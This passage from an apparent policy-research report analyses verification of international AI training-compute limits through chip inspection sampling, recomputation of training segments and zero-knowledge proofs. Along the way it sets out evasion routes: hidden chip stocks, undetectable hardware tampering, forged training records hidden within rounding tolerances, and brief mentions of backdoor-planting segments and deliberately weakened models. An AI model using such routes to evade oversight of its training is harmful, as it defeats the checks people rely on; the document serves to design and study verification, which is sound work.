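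The Verifier can choose p, the probability of catching a violation, to suit the adversary. It corresponds to Aumann and Lindell's deterrence factor, ε. Raising p from 90% to 99% doubles the number of inspections to about 1,540 a year. A p of 10% is enough against a Prover with nine times as much to lose as to gain, and requires only about 35 inspections a year. The Verifier could also take snapshots less often. With p at 90%, taking one every hundred days would cut interruptions tenfold but raise the number of inspections from 771 to about 2,800 a year.

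Detection may still come too late. The Prover in the example could do 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in just over a day by running all its chips at full speed. Monthly inspections would probably detect the run, but by then the Prover would have had weeks to copy the weights. Shavit suggests catching runs before they finish by setting H to a fraction of the real limit and inspecting continually. That could work for a run that takes months, but not for one that takes a weekend.

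### How many inspectors the world would need

Shavit also estimated how many inspectors it would take to monitor all the world's AI chips. To allow for several years of growth after 2023, Shavit assumed ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP with 90% probability within 30 days of its end would take roughly 232,000 chip inspections a year, or about 232 inspectors if each can check 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

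The world has already passed the stock that Shavit assumed, which equals 30 million H100s. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports a July count by Epoch AI of the largest data centres, including some still under construction. They total about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI computing power, which implies a world total of about 44 million. Growth figures give a similar result. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the stock above 15 million in January 2026, and Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. Applying that growth to the January figure gives about 39 million.

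An H100-equivalent is a unit of speed, so a chip that is twice as fast counts as two. This unit suits the formula because a and C matter only through their product, the speed of the whole stock. Inspectors would have to sample chips with probability proportional to their speed, or a Prover could lower its risk of detection by training on the fastest ones.

With 44 million H100-equivalents and Shavit's other values, the formula gives:

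| H, in FLOP | Where the figure comes from | Inspections per year | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty | 3.4 million | 3,400 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | Shavit's example | 340,000 | 340 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | Training of Grok 4 | 6,700 | 7 |

Grok 4 is a 2025 model from Elon Musk's AI company, and Epoch AI lists its training run as the largest known. The staffing levels in all three rows guarantee detection only for runs twice the stated size. To catch runs of the stated size, the Verifier would need about twice as many inspectors, or about 14 for a run like Grok 4's and 6,700 for a run at the draft treaty's limit. The latter is 24 times the number of inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

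Sampling therefore takes few inspections to enforce a rule about the largest runs and many to enforce a low, fixed limit, and the difference is growing. If capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, so will the number of inspections needed to catch a run of fixed size. The computation used to train leading models has grown faster, about fivefold a year by Epoch AI's estimate, so the number needed to catch a frontier run would fall by about half each year. A run of fixed size also becomes a smaller part of the work at a single site. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects one Microsoft site to be able to do over 225 runs of that size a month by the end of 2027.

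The burden would also be uneven between rivals. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. If the present stock is divided in the same way, enforcing a limit with H = 10²⁴ would take about 340 American inspectors in China and 2,400 Chinese inspectors in the United States. A government already worried about espionage might find it hard to accept 2,400 inspectors from a rival.

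All these staff numbers depend on Shavit's expectation that an inspector can check 1,000 chips per year, or about four per working day. No trial has tested this rate. If ruling out tampering by a state's engineers took a day or two of laboratory work per chip, the staff would have to be several times larger. Inspectors also can't save effort by checking whole racks. Most of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, come in racks of 72, according to Epoch AI. A training run would normally occupy the whole rack, so checking the other 71 chips after the first would add little information.

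Shavit assumes that training uses every operation a chip can do, which makes the estimated number of chips to inspect too high. At a more realistic 40%, a run takes two and a half times as many chip-days, and an inspection is that much more likely to find a chip used in it. Training in 8-bit arithmetic would cancel most of this advantage for inspectors, because chips can usually do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones.

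### Testing the assumptions

The formula assumes C is known, but public estimates of the chip stock are rough. Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two. If the directory listed twice as many chips as expected, the Verifier could double the inspections. Chips missing from the directory are a much worse problem. Inspectors never draw them, so a larger sample will not find a training run that uses only unlisted chips.

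A hidden stock of chips could be a small share of the world's total and still be enough for a large training run. Epoch AI estimated from Nvidia's revenue that the company had shipped 2.54 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025, while Nvidia's chief executive put the number at three million. Nothing suggests that anyone hid the difference of about 460,000 chips, but that many chips could repeat Grok 4's training run in under two weeks at full speed, even if each were only as fast as an H100. A directory based on factory records would therefore have to be far more accurate than estimates from revenue.

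Older chips weaken the assumption further. Shavit acknowledged in 2023 that companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to upgrade or even locate them. By October 2025 Nvidia had also shipped four million chips of the H100's generation outside China. None of these chips came with firmware that logs weight snapshots. Their share of the total will shrink quickly if the stock keeps growing as it has, but they can be used for very large training runs for as long as they work.

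Even on a chip in the directory, the firmware has to record the real weights. Different programs store weights in different parts of memory, so the firmware needs a way to locate them. Shavit suggests logging the program along with the memory and checking afterwards, or, more intrusively, letting chips run only code signed by a server the Verifier trusts. The Verifier also has to trust the company that writes the firmware, which is difficult if that company is in the Prover's country.

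Later proposals try to avoid this dependence on logging firmware. Baker and colleagues set out six layers of verification, and Cankaya and colleagues propose network taps that produce hashes outside the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers external sensors that measure a chip's power draw or data traffic, which an inspector would use to judge whether the chip is part of a large training run. These methods replace the firmware, but the Verifier still needs to know where the chips are, and Shavit's arithmetic still applies wherever inspectors check only a sample.

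Shavit doesn't expect firmware to withstand a state with physical access to the chip. The design relies on inspectors noticing the attack afterwards, because most attacks on hardware damage the chip in ways that are nearly impossible to hide, especially if it has tamper-evident packaging. The formula assumes that inspectors will recognise every altered chip they examine. If they recognised only half, and each chip were an independent case, doubling the number of inspections would compensate. But a Prover that finds an undetectable method will use it on every chip in the run, and then every inspection will fail. Shavit mentions two threats that might leave no visible marks: the theft of a chip's secret keys through side channels, and sabotage in the supply chain before the chip reaches its owner. The 90% figure probably depends more on the assumption that inspectors can detect tampering than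 on any other, and the mathematical analysis provides no evidence for it.

Some chips would not take snapshots at all. AI chips also do work such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no simple way for firmware to distinguish it from training. Schools and small research groups might also need exemptions, because compliance would cost them too much. The guarantee then covers only the chips that the Prover agrees to submit, though Shavit hopes that the Verifier can press for a larger share over time. Exempting 1% of the world's stock would leave out 440,000 H100-equivalents, about as many as in the Nvidia example.

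*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes making exemptions safer by having the operator limit the data connection between a small group of chips and everything outside it. The group could still serve users, but it couldn't exchange data fast enough to join a large training run. Inspectors could confirm the limit with special network equipment, visits and cameras. Shavit had suggested restricting the connections of exempt chips but left open how to check them. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) addresses the related problem of recognising training from telemetry (routine measurements of a chip's activity).

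Pooling is the easiest of these problems to solve in theory. If ten companies with 100,000 chips each share the run in the worked example equally, an inspector who audits only one of them, with 771 inspections a year, has a 21% chance of catching the run instead of 90%. Checking all ten at the same rate brings the combined chance back to 90% but takes ten times as many inspections. Shavit therefore proposes treating all Provers as one owner of all the world's chips, which is the basis for the estimate of 232 inspectors. Concentrated ownership makes this more practical, since Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The remainder would still amount to nearly 13 million H100-equivalents today, spread over many smaller owners. A government that stayed outside the agreement could also lend its companies' chips to a run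 without any risk of inspection.

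## Recomputation: checking a training record by repeating parts of it

An inspector can use a weight snapshot from a sampled chip to find a training transcript, but the Prover wrote the transcript and may have forged it. The most direct test is to repeat part of the training. Training is a long series of updates, each computed from the previous weights, the next batch of data and the settings. Anyone who has those inputs can repeat an update and check whether it produces the recorded weights.

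### Repeating random parts of a run

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Before training, the Prover publishes commitments to the data, the settings, the random seed and the starting weights.
2. During training, it saves a checkpoint at regular intervals and commits to each one.
3. After training, it seals the whole record. Only then does a random draw decide which segments, or stretches between two checkpoints, the Verifier will test.
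4. The Verifier loads the checkpoint at the start of each chosen segment, trains through the segment on the declared data and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

A checkpoint has to hold more than the weights. The optimizer, which turns measured errors into changes to the weights, usually keeps running averages from earlier steps. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) also saves those averages, the state of the random number generator, and the run's position in the data and in the learning-rate schedule. If any of these is missing, an honest repetition can end at different weights.

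The idea goes back to *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), by Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, who wanted to settle disputes over who had trained a model and to check work that a customer had outsourced. Their record lists the intermediate weights, the data that produced each set of weights, signatures of that data, and the settings. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives a compact definition. Let θᵢ be the weights at checkpoint i, xᵢ the data that follows, and g the training procedure. The record is valid if, at every checkpoint,

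d(θᵢ₊₁, g(θᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ τ,

where d measures the distance between two sets of weights and τ is a tolerance for small differences. To save computation, the Verifier repeated only the largest updates, since honest updates tend to be small. It also tested whether the starting weights looked like a random draw. Fewer than ten updates are enough to fail that test, which makes it hard to pass off a partly trained model as a fresh start.

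Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* recounts that researchers later showed a Prover could forge such records. Newer designs therefore require the Prover to seal the record before it can know which parts the Verifier will test, and they compare the results more strictly.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a protocol in which the Prover commits to the random seed in advance, so it can't look for a convenient one afterwards. The protocol also tests for memorization, because a model briefly overfits to data it has just been trained on. If the record puts a document shortly before a checkpoint, the model at that checkpoint should predict the document unusually well. The paper's tests caught every attack then known against proof-of-learning. The memorization test shows that the model was trained on the declared data, but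 it doesn't rule out training on other data as well. A small amount of undeclared data hardly matters for a limit on FLOP, but it matters a lot for a rule about what a model may learn.

### How many checks are enough

Let p be the share of segments in the record that are false. (In the formula for sampling chips, p was the probability of detection.) A random check misses with probability 1 − p, and k independent checks all miss with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The Verifier therefore finds at least one false segment with probability

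1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Cankaya and colleagues give the example of 3,200 checks on a record of which 0.1% is false. Since 0.999³²⁰⁰ is about 0.04, the checks have a 96% chance of exposing the record. This probability doesn't depend on the record's size, so a long run needs no more checks than a short one. A 10% chance of exposure is enough to deter a covert adversary with nine times as much to lose as to gain, and that takes only 106 checks.

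The compute needed depends on the size of the run. Suppose the record of Llama 3.1 405B's training, which took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, were divided into 320,000 equal segments. Repeating 3,200 of them would take 1% of that compute, or 3.8 × 10²³ FLOP. A Verifier with 1,000 H100s would need about eleven days at 40% utilisation, and the chips would have cost about $31 million at 2025 prices.

Storing the checkpoints is harder. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, put one copy of the weights of a model this size at about 810 gigabytes. Checkpoints for 320,000 segments would fill about 260,000 terabytes, not counting the optimizer's averages. With only 1,000 segments, the weights would take a manageable 810 terabytes, but repeating 1% of the run would then mean ten checks, and the chance of catching a record that is 0.1% false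 would fall from 96% to 1%. If a repetition can match the original exactly, the Prover can keep the larger number of segments without storing every checkpoint. It publishes a hash of every intermediate state, stores only a few states in full, and recreates any other on request by retraining from the nearest stored one.

Random checks are unlikely to catch a single false segment. If one of the 320,000 is false, the 3,200 checks have a 1% chance of finding it, and the Verifier would have to repeat 90% of the run to raise that chance to 90%. The same problem affects small runs. According to Xia and colleagues, ten checks of a 200-step fine-tuning run have a 5% chance of catching a false step if there is only one, 23% if there are five and 41% if there are ten.

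A single segment can be enough to do harm, because a few data points can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off, as Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B*. The danger is greater for a limit on FLOP. A segment in the record consists of two sets of weights and a claim about how the first led to the second. If the claim is false, any amount of undeclared training could have taken place between them.

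The Verifier is more likely to catch false steps if it concentrates its checks on suspicious ones, as Jia and colleagues did with the largest updates. Xia and colleagues rank steps by how unusual their reported error and update size are, and check the highest-ranked steps more often. In tests on a model with 7 billion parameters, the top group contained 9 of 15 steps with a false learning rate but only 1 of 15 steps that the trainer had skipped. On a smaller model, with the number of checks set to give a 90% chance of hitting a false step, the ranking cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two learning-rate cases compared with plain random sampling, but increased it by 38% for skipped steps. The Prover also supplies the figures used for the ranking, so a careful cheater can smooth them. The Verifier therefore still needs to make some purely random checks.

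### Fingerprinting every update

*Training Witnesses*, the September 2026 proposal by Houjun Liu and Pratyusha Sharma, avoids the storage problem by checking updates during the run. A small program, the attestor, runs beside the training on the Prover's machine. For every update, it records hashes of the data and the optimizer's state, and fingerprints of the weights before and after. It immediately repeats about 1% of the updates, chosen at random. The Verifier later reads the signed record and doesn't need its own cluster.

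The attestor makes a fingerprint by multiplying each weight matrix by a fixed set of random directions and hashing the result, which is quick enough to do at every update. Liu and Sharma prove that changing only a few weights always alters the product, so a Prover can't hide a small edit. An edit to many weights could leave the fingerprint unchanged, so the attestor also compares one randomly chosen weight during a check. It also confirms that each update starts from the weights the previous one ended with, which prevents the Prover from swapping the weights between updates.

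Under these rules an honest run always passes. A dishonest run is less likely to pass the more false updates it contains, since each has to escape detection separately. If the attestor repeats 1% of updates and recognises every false one it repeats, 300 false updates all escape about 5% of the time, while a single one escapes 99% of the time. The method makes small, isolated edits to the weights very hard, but it doesn't make an isolated false update hard unless the attestor repeats far more than 1%. The proven bound is also much weaker for an update designed to leave the fingerprint unchanged, because a check then detects it only if the randomly picked weight is one of the altered ones. Liu and Sharma tried to construct such changes in experiments on a model with 100 million parameters, and the fingerprint detected every altered model they report.

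The price is moderate. Training a model with 2 billion parameters on two H100s took at most 19% more time and 11% more memory.

The assumptions are more demanding. The Verifier must hold the complete starting state and count an abandoned run as a failure. Otherwise, the Prover could keep restarting until the draw missed its false updates. Most importantly, the Prover must be unable to copy, alter or imitate the attestor, which is obfuscated software on a machine that the Prover owns. Liu and Sharma describe this as a reasonable engineering boundary and say they haven't had a full security audit. They gave an AI agent eight hours to produce a false record that would pass, and it failed. This gives some reassurance for the system's intended use, a public ranking of research models, but very little against a state that can assign a team of engineers to the problem for a year. A cryptographic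 proof could replace the attestor, but it would require much more computation.

### Why two honest runs differ

Even an accurate record can fail the exact-match check described so far. Two runs of the same program on the same data often end at slightly different weights because computers round numbers.

The order in which a computer adds 16-bit floating-point numbers can change the answer, because these numbers can take only certain values, which lie 32 apart near the top of the range. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding 65,504, −65,504 and 1. If the computer adds the first two numbers first, it gets 0, and adding 1 makes the total 1. If it adds the last two first, the exact result of −65,503 isn't one of the possible values and rounds to −65,504, so the total is 0.

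An AI chip splits each long sum among thousands of small units that work at the same time. Different chips split it differently, which changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. Badash and colleagues ran the same short calculation on two Nvidia chips and got 0.0020 on an A100 and 0 on an L40S. The order of addition is the main cause of such differences, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026). Other causes include the handling of numbers very close to zero and random number generators that differ from chip to chip. In training, every small difference enters the next update, so the gap between two runs can grow.

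Proof-of-learning dealt with this through the tolerance τ, and the tolerance is exactly the room a cheater has. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, measured how much room. They let an attacker who knew the rule change chosen predictions of a language model with 4 billion parameters, as far as the tolerance allowed. The longer the segment, the more honest runs drift apart and the looser the tolerance has to be:

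| Steps per segment | Attacks that succeed when the Verifier compares weights | Attacks that succeed when it compares gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 5% | 0% |
| 100 | 13% | 0% |
| 400 | 31% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 0% |

For an image model, 60% of the attacks passed the comparison of weights even with one step per segment.

The last column shows Su and colleagues' own method, which compares gradients, the raw corrections that training computes before the optimizer applies them. They compare gradients because later operations can shrink a deviation before it reaches the weights. They also replace the single distance with a profile of small, medium and large differences, since a large change in a few places can go unnoticed in a single number. To set the limits, they ran honest training on ten models of graphics chip and recorded how far the results differed.

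In a modelled fine-tuning run of a million steps, with a committee of five repeating 5% of the segments, the system added 14.3% to the computation. Saving a checkpoint every 2,000 steps instead of at every step cut storage by a factor of 1,996. The zero in the table applies only to segments that the committee repeats, so a lone false segment would still escape detection 95% of the time. To compensate, OVIG requires the provider to post a deposit, which it loses if a check fails. Repeating 5% of the run instead of 1% reduces the necessary deposit from about $2,400 to $490. The same trade-off between the chance of detection and the size of the penalty applies to a covert adversary. However, a state posts no deposit, and nobody has tried the method on a full training run from scratch. The method also assumes that most of the committee is honest and does not cover attacks on the optimizer's state.

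Any tolerance also produces false alarms. When Su and colleagues applied limits from one set-up to another, the method rejected 0.055% of honest segments on average and 1.1% in the worst case. Even at the average rate, 3,200 checks of an honest run would produce nearly two false accusations, which justifies some extra effort to make results match exactly.

### Making the results match exactly

The cost of recomputation depends on where the Verifier repeats the work. Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism (getting the same result every time on the same machine) from reproducibility (getting the same result on different hardware too).

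Training can be made deterministic with a fairly small slowdown. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues fixed the order of operations in the training of a Llama model with 7 billion parameters on eight H100s, and the run took 1.6% to 8.2% longer. Xia and colleagues repeated 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the results matched bit for bit. Determinism is harder for very large models, where developers split single layers across several chips. The chips must then add up partial results over fast links, and the available deterministic settings for this reduce the links' bandwidth by 64% to 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose writing a special program for this step.

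The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that its software is deterministic from end to end with minimal loss of speed, and that determinism helps its engineers find faults. Developers may therefore want determinism even if no inspector asks for it. The Verifier would still need the same kind of chip and the same software as the Prover.

Making training reproducible across different hardware costs much more. To do this, Donaghy and colleagues made every chip add numbers in the same order and match the behavior of the least capable device. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 48 H100s for a month and published the data, the code and a hash for every step. Anyone can repeat a step on a home computer and check that the result matches bit for bit. The run cost about five times as much as an ordinary one, an increase that would be prohibitive for a frontier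 developer. By the 6PD formula, it used about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 1% of the draft treaty's limit.

Hawkeye puts the burden on the Verifier instead. Badash and colleagues fed chosen numbers to three generations of Nvidia chips to work out the order in which each one adds and where it rounds. Their software uses these findings to reproduce a chip's matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor. All the large multiplications they tested matched to the last bit, and the Prover only has to say which chip it used. Matrix multiplication makes up most of training but not all of it, and the Prover's software must still keep to a fixed order of operations. Ordinary processors are also far slower than AI chips, so the method suits spot checks better than long segments. The tests included the H100's generation but not its successor, Blackwell.

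Exact results also allow a referee to settle a dispute with almost no computation. In *Verde* (2025), two providers do the same job and commit to every step. If their final results differ, the referee checks whether they agreed at the halfway point, then keeps halving the stretch that contains the first difference. In a run of a million steps, twenty checks find the first step on which they differ. A similar search inside that step finds the first differing operation, and the referee performs only that one. The verdict is correct if at least one provider is honest. The full version has a defect for treaty use, because the second provider repeats the whole run and ends up with the model. Gensyn, the company behind Verde, also describes a version in which the second provider repeats only one randomly chosen segment, which brings back the problem of the lone false segment.

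### Who repeats the work, and what the result covers

Repeating even one segment requires the weights, the data and the training program, which the Prover most wants to protect. Xia and colleagues let the auditor see all three, and Su and colleagues offer no privacy during an audit. That can work for a customer checking its own contractor. It might also work for a domestic regulator, whose staff are under a legal duty of confidence and could repeat segments on the company's premises.

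For cases where the Verifier is a rival state, Cankaya and colleagues assume a separate, secure cluster. The Prover sends in the data behind the hashes that the Verifier has picked, the cluster repeats the work, and the Verifier learns the outcome without seeing the data. Both sides must trust the machines in this cluster and control everything that leaves it. That is easier than trusting a whole data centre, because the cluster is smaller and does only one job, but it still has to be large enough to repeat a useful share of a frontier run. The attestor in *Training Witnesses* removes the need for a second cluster, but verification then depends entirely on trusting one piece of software. With zero-knowledge proofs, the Verifier would not need to recompute anything.

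A successful check would establish much of the first of the three claims, that the Prover describes its declared runs truthfully. It would also help with the weakness in company reports, which is that developers derive utilisation from the same formula that the utilisation figure is meant to confirm. A Verifier that repeats a segment on similar chips can measure for itself how long the work takes.

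A replay starts from the declared data, so it doesn't reveal how much inference was used to generate synthetic text in that data. It also misses the inference used to generate a model's attempts in reinforcement learning if the record lists those attempts as data and the Verifier repeats only the learning. A replay can show that the calculations are correct, but not that the declared chips performed them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that commitments from the Prover alone could give a consistent account of a run that never took place, so they want an independent record of the traffic between machines. Weight snapshots from the chips could serve the same purpose.

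Checking the record of one run also doesn't reveal other runs. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and declares a run on 10,000 of them, and the Verifier repeats every step and finds no error. At 40% utilisation, an undeclared run on the other 90,000 chips could exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about eight hours.

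## Cryptography: zero-knowledge proofs that training was done as declared

Repeating a Prover's training requires access to its weights and data, even if only a program in a sealed cluster has that access. With a zero-knowledge proof, the weights and data never leave the Prover's machines, and the Verifier can check the proof in seconds on an ordinary computer. Constructing the proof, however, takes a lot of computation. For a frontier model, proving every step would take many times as much computation as the training itself, so the most detailed proposal for models of that size is to prove only random samples.

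### One training step as a set of equations

A training step applies a fixed rule to the old weights and a batch of data to produce new weights. To prove the step, the Prover commits to all three and shows that the rule produces the new weights from the other two.

A toy model has a single weight, w, and predicts an answer by multiplying its input, x, by w. The weight starts at 3, and the training data is one example with input x = 2 and correct answer y = 10. The training rule is to subtract a quarter of the gradient from the weight.

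| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | p = w × x | 6 |
| Error | e = p − y | −4 |
| Gradient | g = e × x | −8 |
| New weight | w′ = w − g/4 | 5 |

The Prover publishes commitments to all these numbers, including the intermediate ones. It then has to show that the numbers behind the commitments satisfy four equations:

p − wx = 0, e − p + y = 0, g − ex = 0, 4(w′ − w) + g = 0.

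The Verifier can test all four at once by choosing a random number r after the Prover has committed, and asking for proof that

(p − wx) + r(e − p + y) + r²(g − ex) + r³(4(w′ − w) + g) = 0.

If the Prover followed the rule, the left side is zero for every r. Suppose it committed to a new weight of 6 instead. The last bracket is then 4, the left side is 4r³, and the test fails unless r is 0. More generally, a Prover that breaks any of the equations can pass for at most three values of r. Typical systems draw r from about 2²⁵⁴ possible numbers, so the chance of passing is negligible. The commitments' mathematical structure lets the Prover show that the left side is zero without opening any of them.

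The Verifier learns that the Prover knows an old weight, an example and a new weight that match the commitments and obey the rule. It doesn't learn that the weight went from 3 to 5, whether 10 was the correct answer, or how the Prover arrived at the starting weight of 3. The origin of the starting weight matters for a limit on FLOP, because a proof that starts from partly trained weights leaves out the computation that produced them. A complete proof would therefore have to begin with weights generated from a declared random seed.

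### From one weight to billions

A real step has the same structure but far more equations. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the main techniques that keep the proof short. Most of the computation in training is matrix multiplication, and each entry of a matrix product is a long sum of products. A procedure called sumcheck lets the Prover prove that such a sum is correct over a series of rounds. In each round, the Verifier sends a random number, the Prover replies with a short polynomial, and the number of terms left to check halves, so a sum of 16,384 products takes 14 rounds.

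Some operations, such as exponentials, are hard to express using addition and multiplication. For these, both sides agree on a table of all valid input-output pairs, and the Prover shows that every pair it used is in the table.

The Prover can complete these rounds without the Verifier present by taking each random number from a hash of everything it has committed to so far. The Prover can't predict or control this hash. The rounds produce a file that anyone can check later.

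The proof depends on cryptographic assumptions instead of trust in a chip maker. Many systems assume that nobody can compute discrete logarithms on an elliptic curve, and much ordinary internet traffic relies on the same assumption. A Prover that could compute them could open one commitment to two different numbers and forge proofs. These systems also assume that the hash function behaves like a source of random numbers. A large quantum computer could compute the discrete logarithms, but commitments built only from hashes would probably remain secure.

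*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) points out that people in the cryptocurrency world often use "zero-knowledge" for any short proof of a long computation, whether or not it hides anything. A treaty would need proofs that are short and also hide information.

### What existing systems prove

*zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) proved complete training steps of an image-recognition network with eight layers and 10 million parameters. Training repeats the same few operations in every layer and every step, so zkDL stacked the repetitions and proved them together. Proving the operations one after another took 49 seconds per step, but proving 1,024 steps together took 0.86 seconds per step. Another system, Kaizen, took about 15 minutes per step for a different kind of image network of similar size.

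Language models are much larger and use more complicated operations. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presented a system, now known as VeriLoRA, that proves steps of LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that freezes the original model and trains small matrices added to it. The system works on models with up to 13 billion parameters. Proving a step on a single text sample took about 250 seconds for the slowest 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, proving 10,000 such steps would take one chip four weeks, not counting the time for commitments.

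The proof in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) covers only the finished model, not its training. The developer commits to the final weights before the auditor chooses some text, then proves how well the committed model predicts that text. This takes one pass through the model, however long the training was.

| System | Model | What the proof covers | Time to prove | Size | Time to check |
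|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | 10 million parameters | Full training steps, 64 images each | 0.86 s per step | 0.03 kB per step, plus 8.7 kB of commitments | 0.19 s per step |
| VeriLoRA | 13 billion parameters | One LoRA step on one text sample | 249 s, plus 554 s for commitments | 233 MB of commitments | 3.7 s |
| zkLLMPoT | 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | Prediction error of finished weights on 512 tokens | 41 to 59 s, plus 138 to 206 s to commit to the weights | 17 to 20 MB | Under 0.5 s |

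All three teams used Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100. zkLLMPoT's proving time rises to 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. Liang and colleagues measured the main operations separately and added up the times, so a complete proof may take somewhat longer.

None of these results is a proof of a whole training run of a large language model. To prove a run, the Prover has to start each step's proof from the committed weights with which the previous one ended. It can then fold these proofs into one. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) does this for fine-tuning, and aims for proofs smaller than 250 kilobytes per step and 3 megabytes for a full pass through the data. Folding saves work for the Verifier, but the Prover still has to prove every step.

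If the rule limits FLOP, a proof of an outcome, such as zkLLMPoT's, can't replace a proof of the training run, because two models may predict a text equally well even if one took ten times as much computation to train. A regulator could still use the proven score in Erben and colleagues' comparison of a model's performance with its declared computation. The regulator would get the score without access to the weights, and the developer couldn't train the model on the test text beforehand. However, a deliberately weakened model would still evade the comparison.

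### Cost and arithmetic

According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, Baker and colleagues estimated that a zero-knowledge proof multiplies the computation needed for training by about 5 × 10⁵. A proof for a run at the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would take 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. All of the world's 44 million H100-equivalents, running at full speed, would need about 130 days to produce it.

Xia and colleagues explain why these proofs take so much time and memory. AI chips get their speed from multiplying 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, but many proofs use numbers about 256 bits long, which a chip has to process in pieces. The proof also has to account for every intermediate value, and these far outnumber the weights. Proving one LoRA step of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and fits on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the software handles one layer at a time.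 The Prover has to commit to much of this data, and moving it in and out of the chip takes more time.

Xia and colleagues put VeriLoRA's proving time at about a thousand times the duration of the training step, far below Baker and colleagues' factor. However, VeriLoRA doesn't have to prove any updates to the original model, because LoRA freezes it. A step on a single sample probably also uses the chip inefficiently, which lowers the ratio.

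Inference is easier to prove than training because the weights stay the same, and such proofs have become faster. Xia and colleagues list a 2024 system that needed about 0.39 seconds per token for a model with 13 billion parameters, and a recent one from the company Attestable that needs 0.019 seconds for a model with 31 billion. The systems differ in hardware and security level, so the twentyfold difference is only a rough measure of the improvement. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of governance tools for inference, found that none of the four vendors it examined offered such proofs as a product.

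The second obstacle is that the usual proofs describe a different calculation from the one the chips perform, and faster provers would not remove it. Proof systems work in a finite field, a set of whole numbers in which arithmetic wraps around at a large prime, as hours wrap around at twelve on a clock. This arithmetic is exact, whereas chips round their results, which therefore depend on the order in which numbers are added.

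Developers of proof systems therefore convert the model to whole numbers first. Sun and colleagues multiplied every value by 2¹⁶ and stored the result as a 32-bit integer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider the resulting mismatch acceptable for inference. In training, small differences carry over from step to step, so the proof would describe a parallel run that ends with slightly different weights from those of the model the company uses. A Verifier that allowed for the difference would give a cheating Prover room to hide changes, as the tolerance in recomputation does. Training in whole numbers would remove the mismatch, but no frontier model has been trained entirely that way.

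### Proving random samples of a real run

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue in their June 2026 paper that both obstacles come from how earlier systems work, not from zero-knowledge proofs themselves. Their design checks the chips' own rounded arithmetic and proves only a sample of it.

Before training, the Prover writes a specification of one complete training step, listing every operation, the number format, the rounding, the order of addition, the random seeds and the way the chips exchange data. The Prover then publishes a hash that commits it to the specification, the starting weights and the dataset. The Prover keeps the specification secret, which addresses the objection by Baker and colleagues that earlier methods reveal the model's architecture.

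The Verifier then picks random examples from the committed dataset, and the Prover trains on them for one step and proves that it followed the specification. This first proof links the written description to a real computation. Because the Verifier picks the examples after the commitment, the Prover can't prepare the step in advance.

During training, the chips hash six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step. They use a Merkle tree, which hashes the values in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, until a single hash remains. The Prover publishes this final hash. It can later show that a given value was among a billion by revealing about 30 hashes along the path to it. The training must be deterministic so that the Prover can reproduce the same values on request.

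Because all of these hashes come from the Prover, network taps independently record hashes of the data that the servers exchange. The proof has to be consistent with both sets of hashes.

Once the record is sealed, a random seed determines which steps, layers and numbers the Verifier will test. The Verifier committed to this seed before training. The Prover repeats the selected work on its own chips and feeds the results into a public checking program. This program runs inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which proves that the program ran correctly while hiding its inputs. The program first confirms that the numbers match the published hashes. It then checks the arithmetic by splitting each floating-point number into its sign, exponent and mantissa, which are whole numbers, and reproducing the chip's rounding. This method uses the finite field only to prove facts about the chip's calculation,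 not to replace that calculation.

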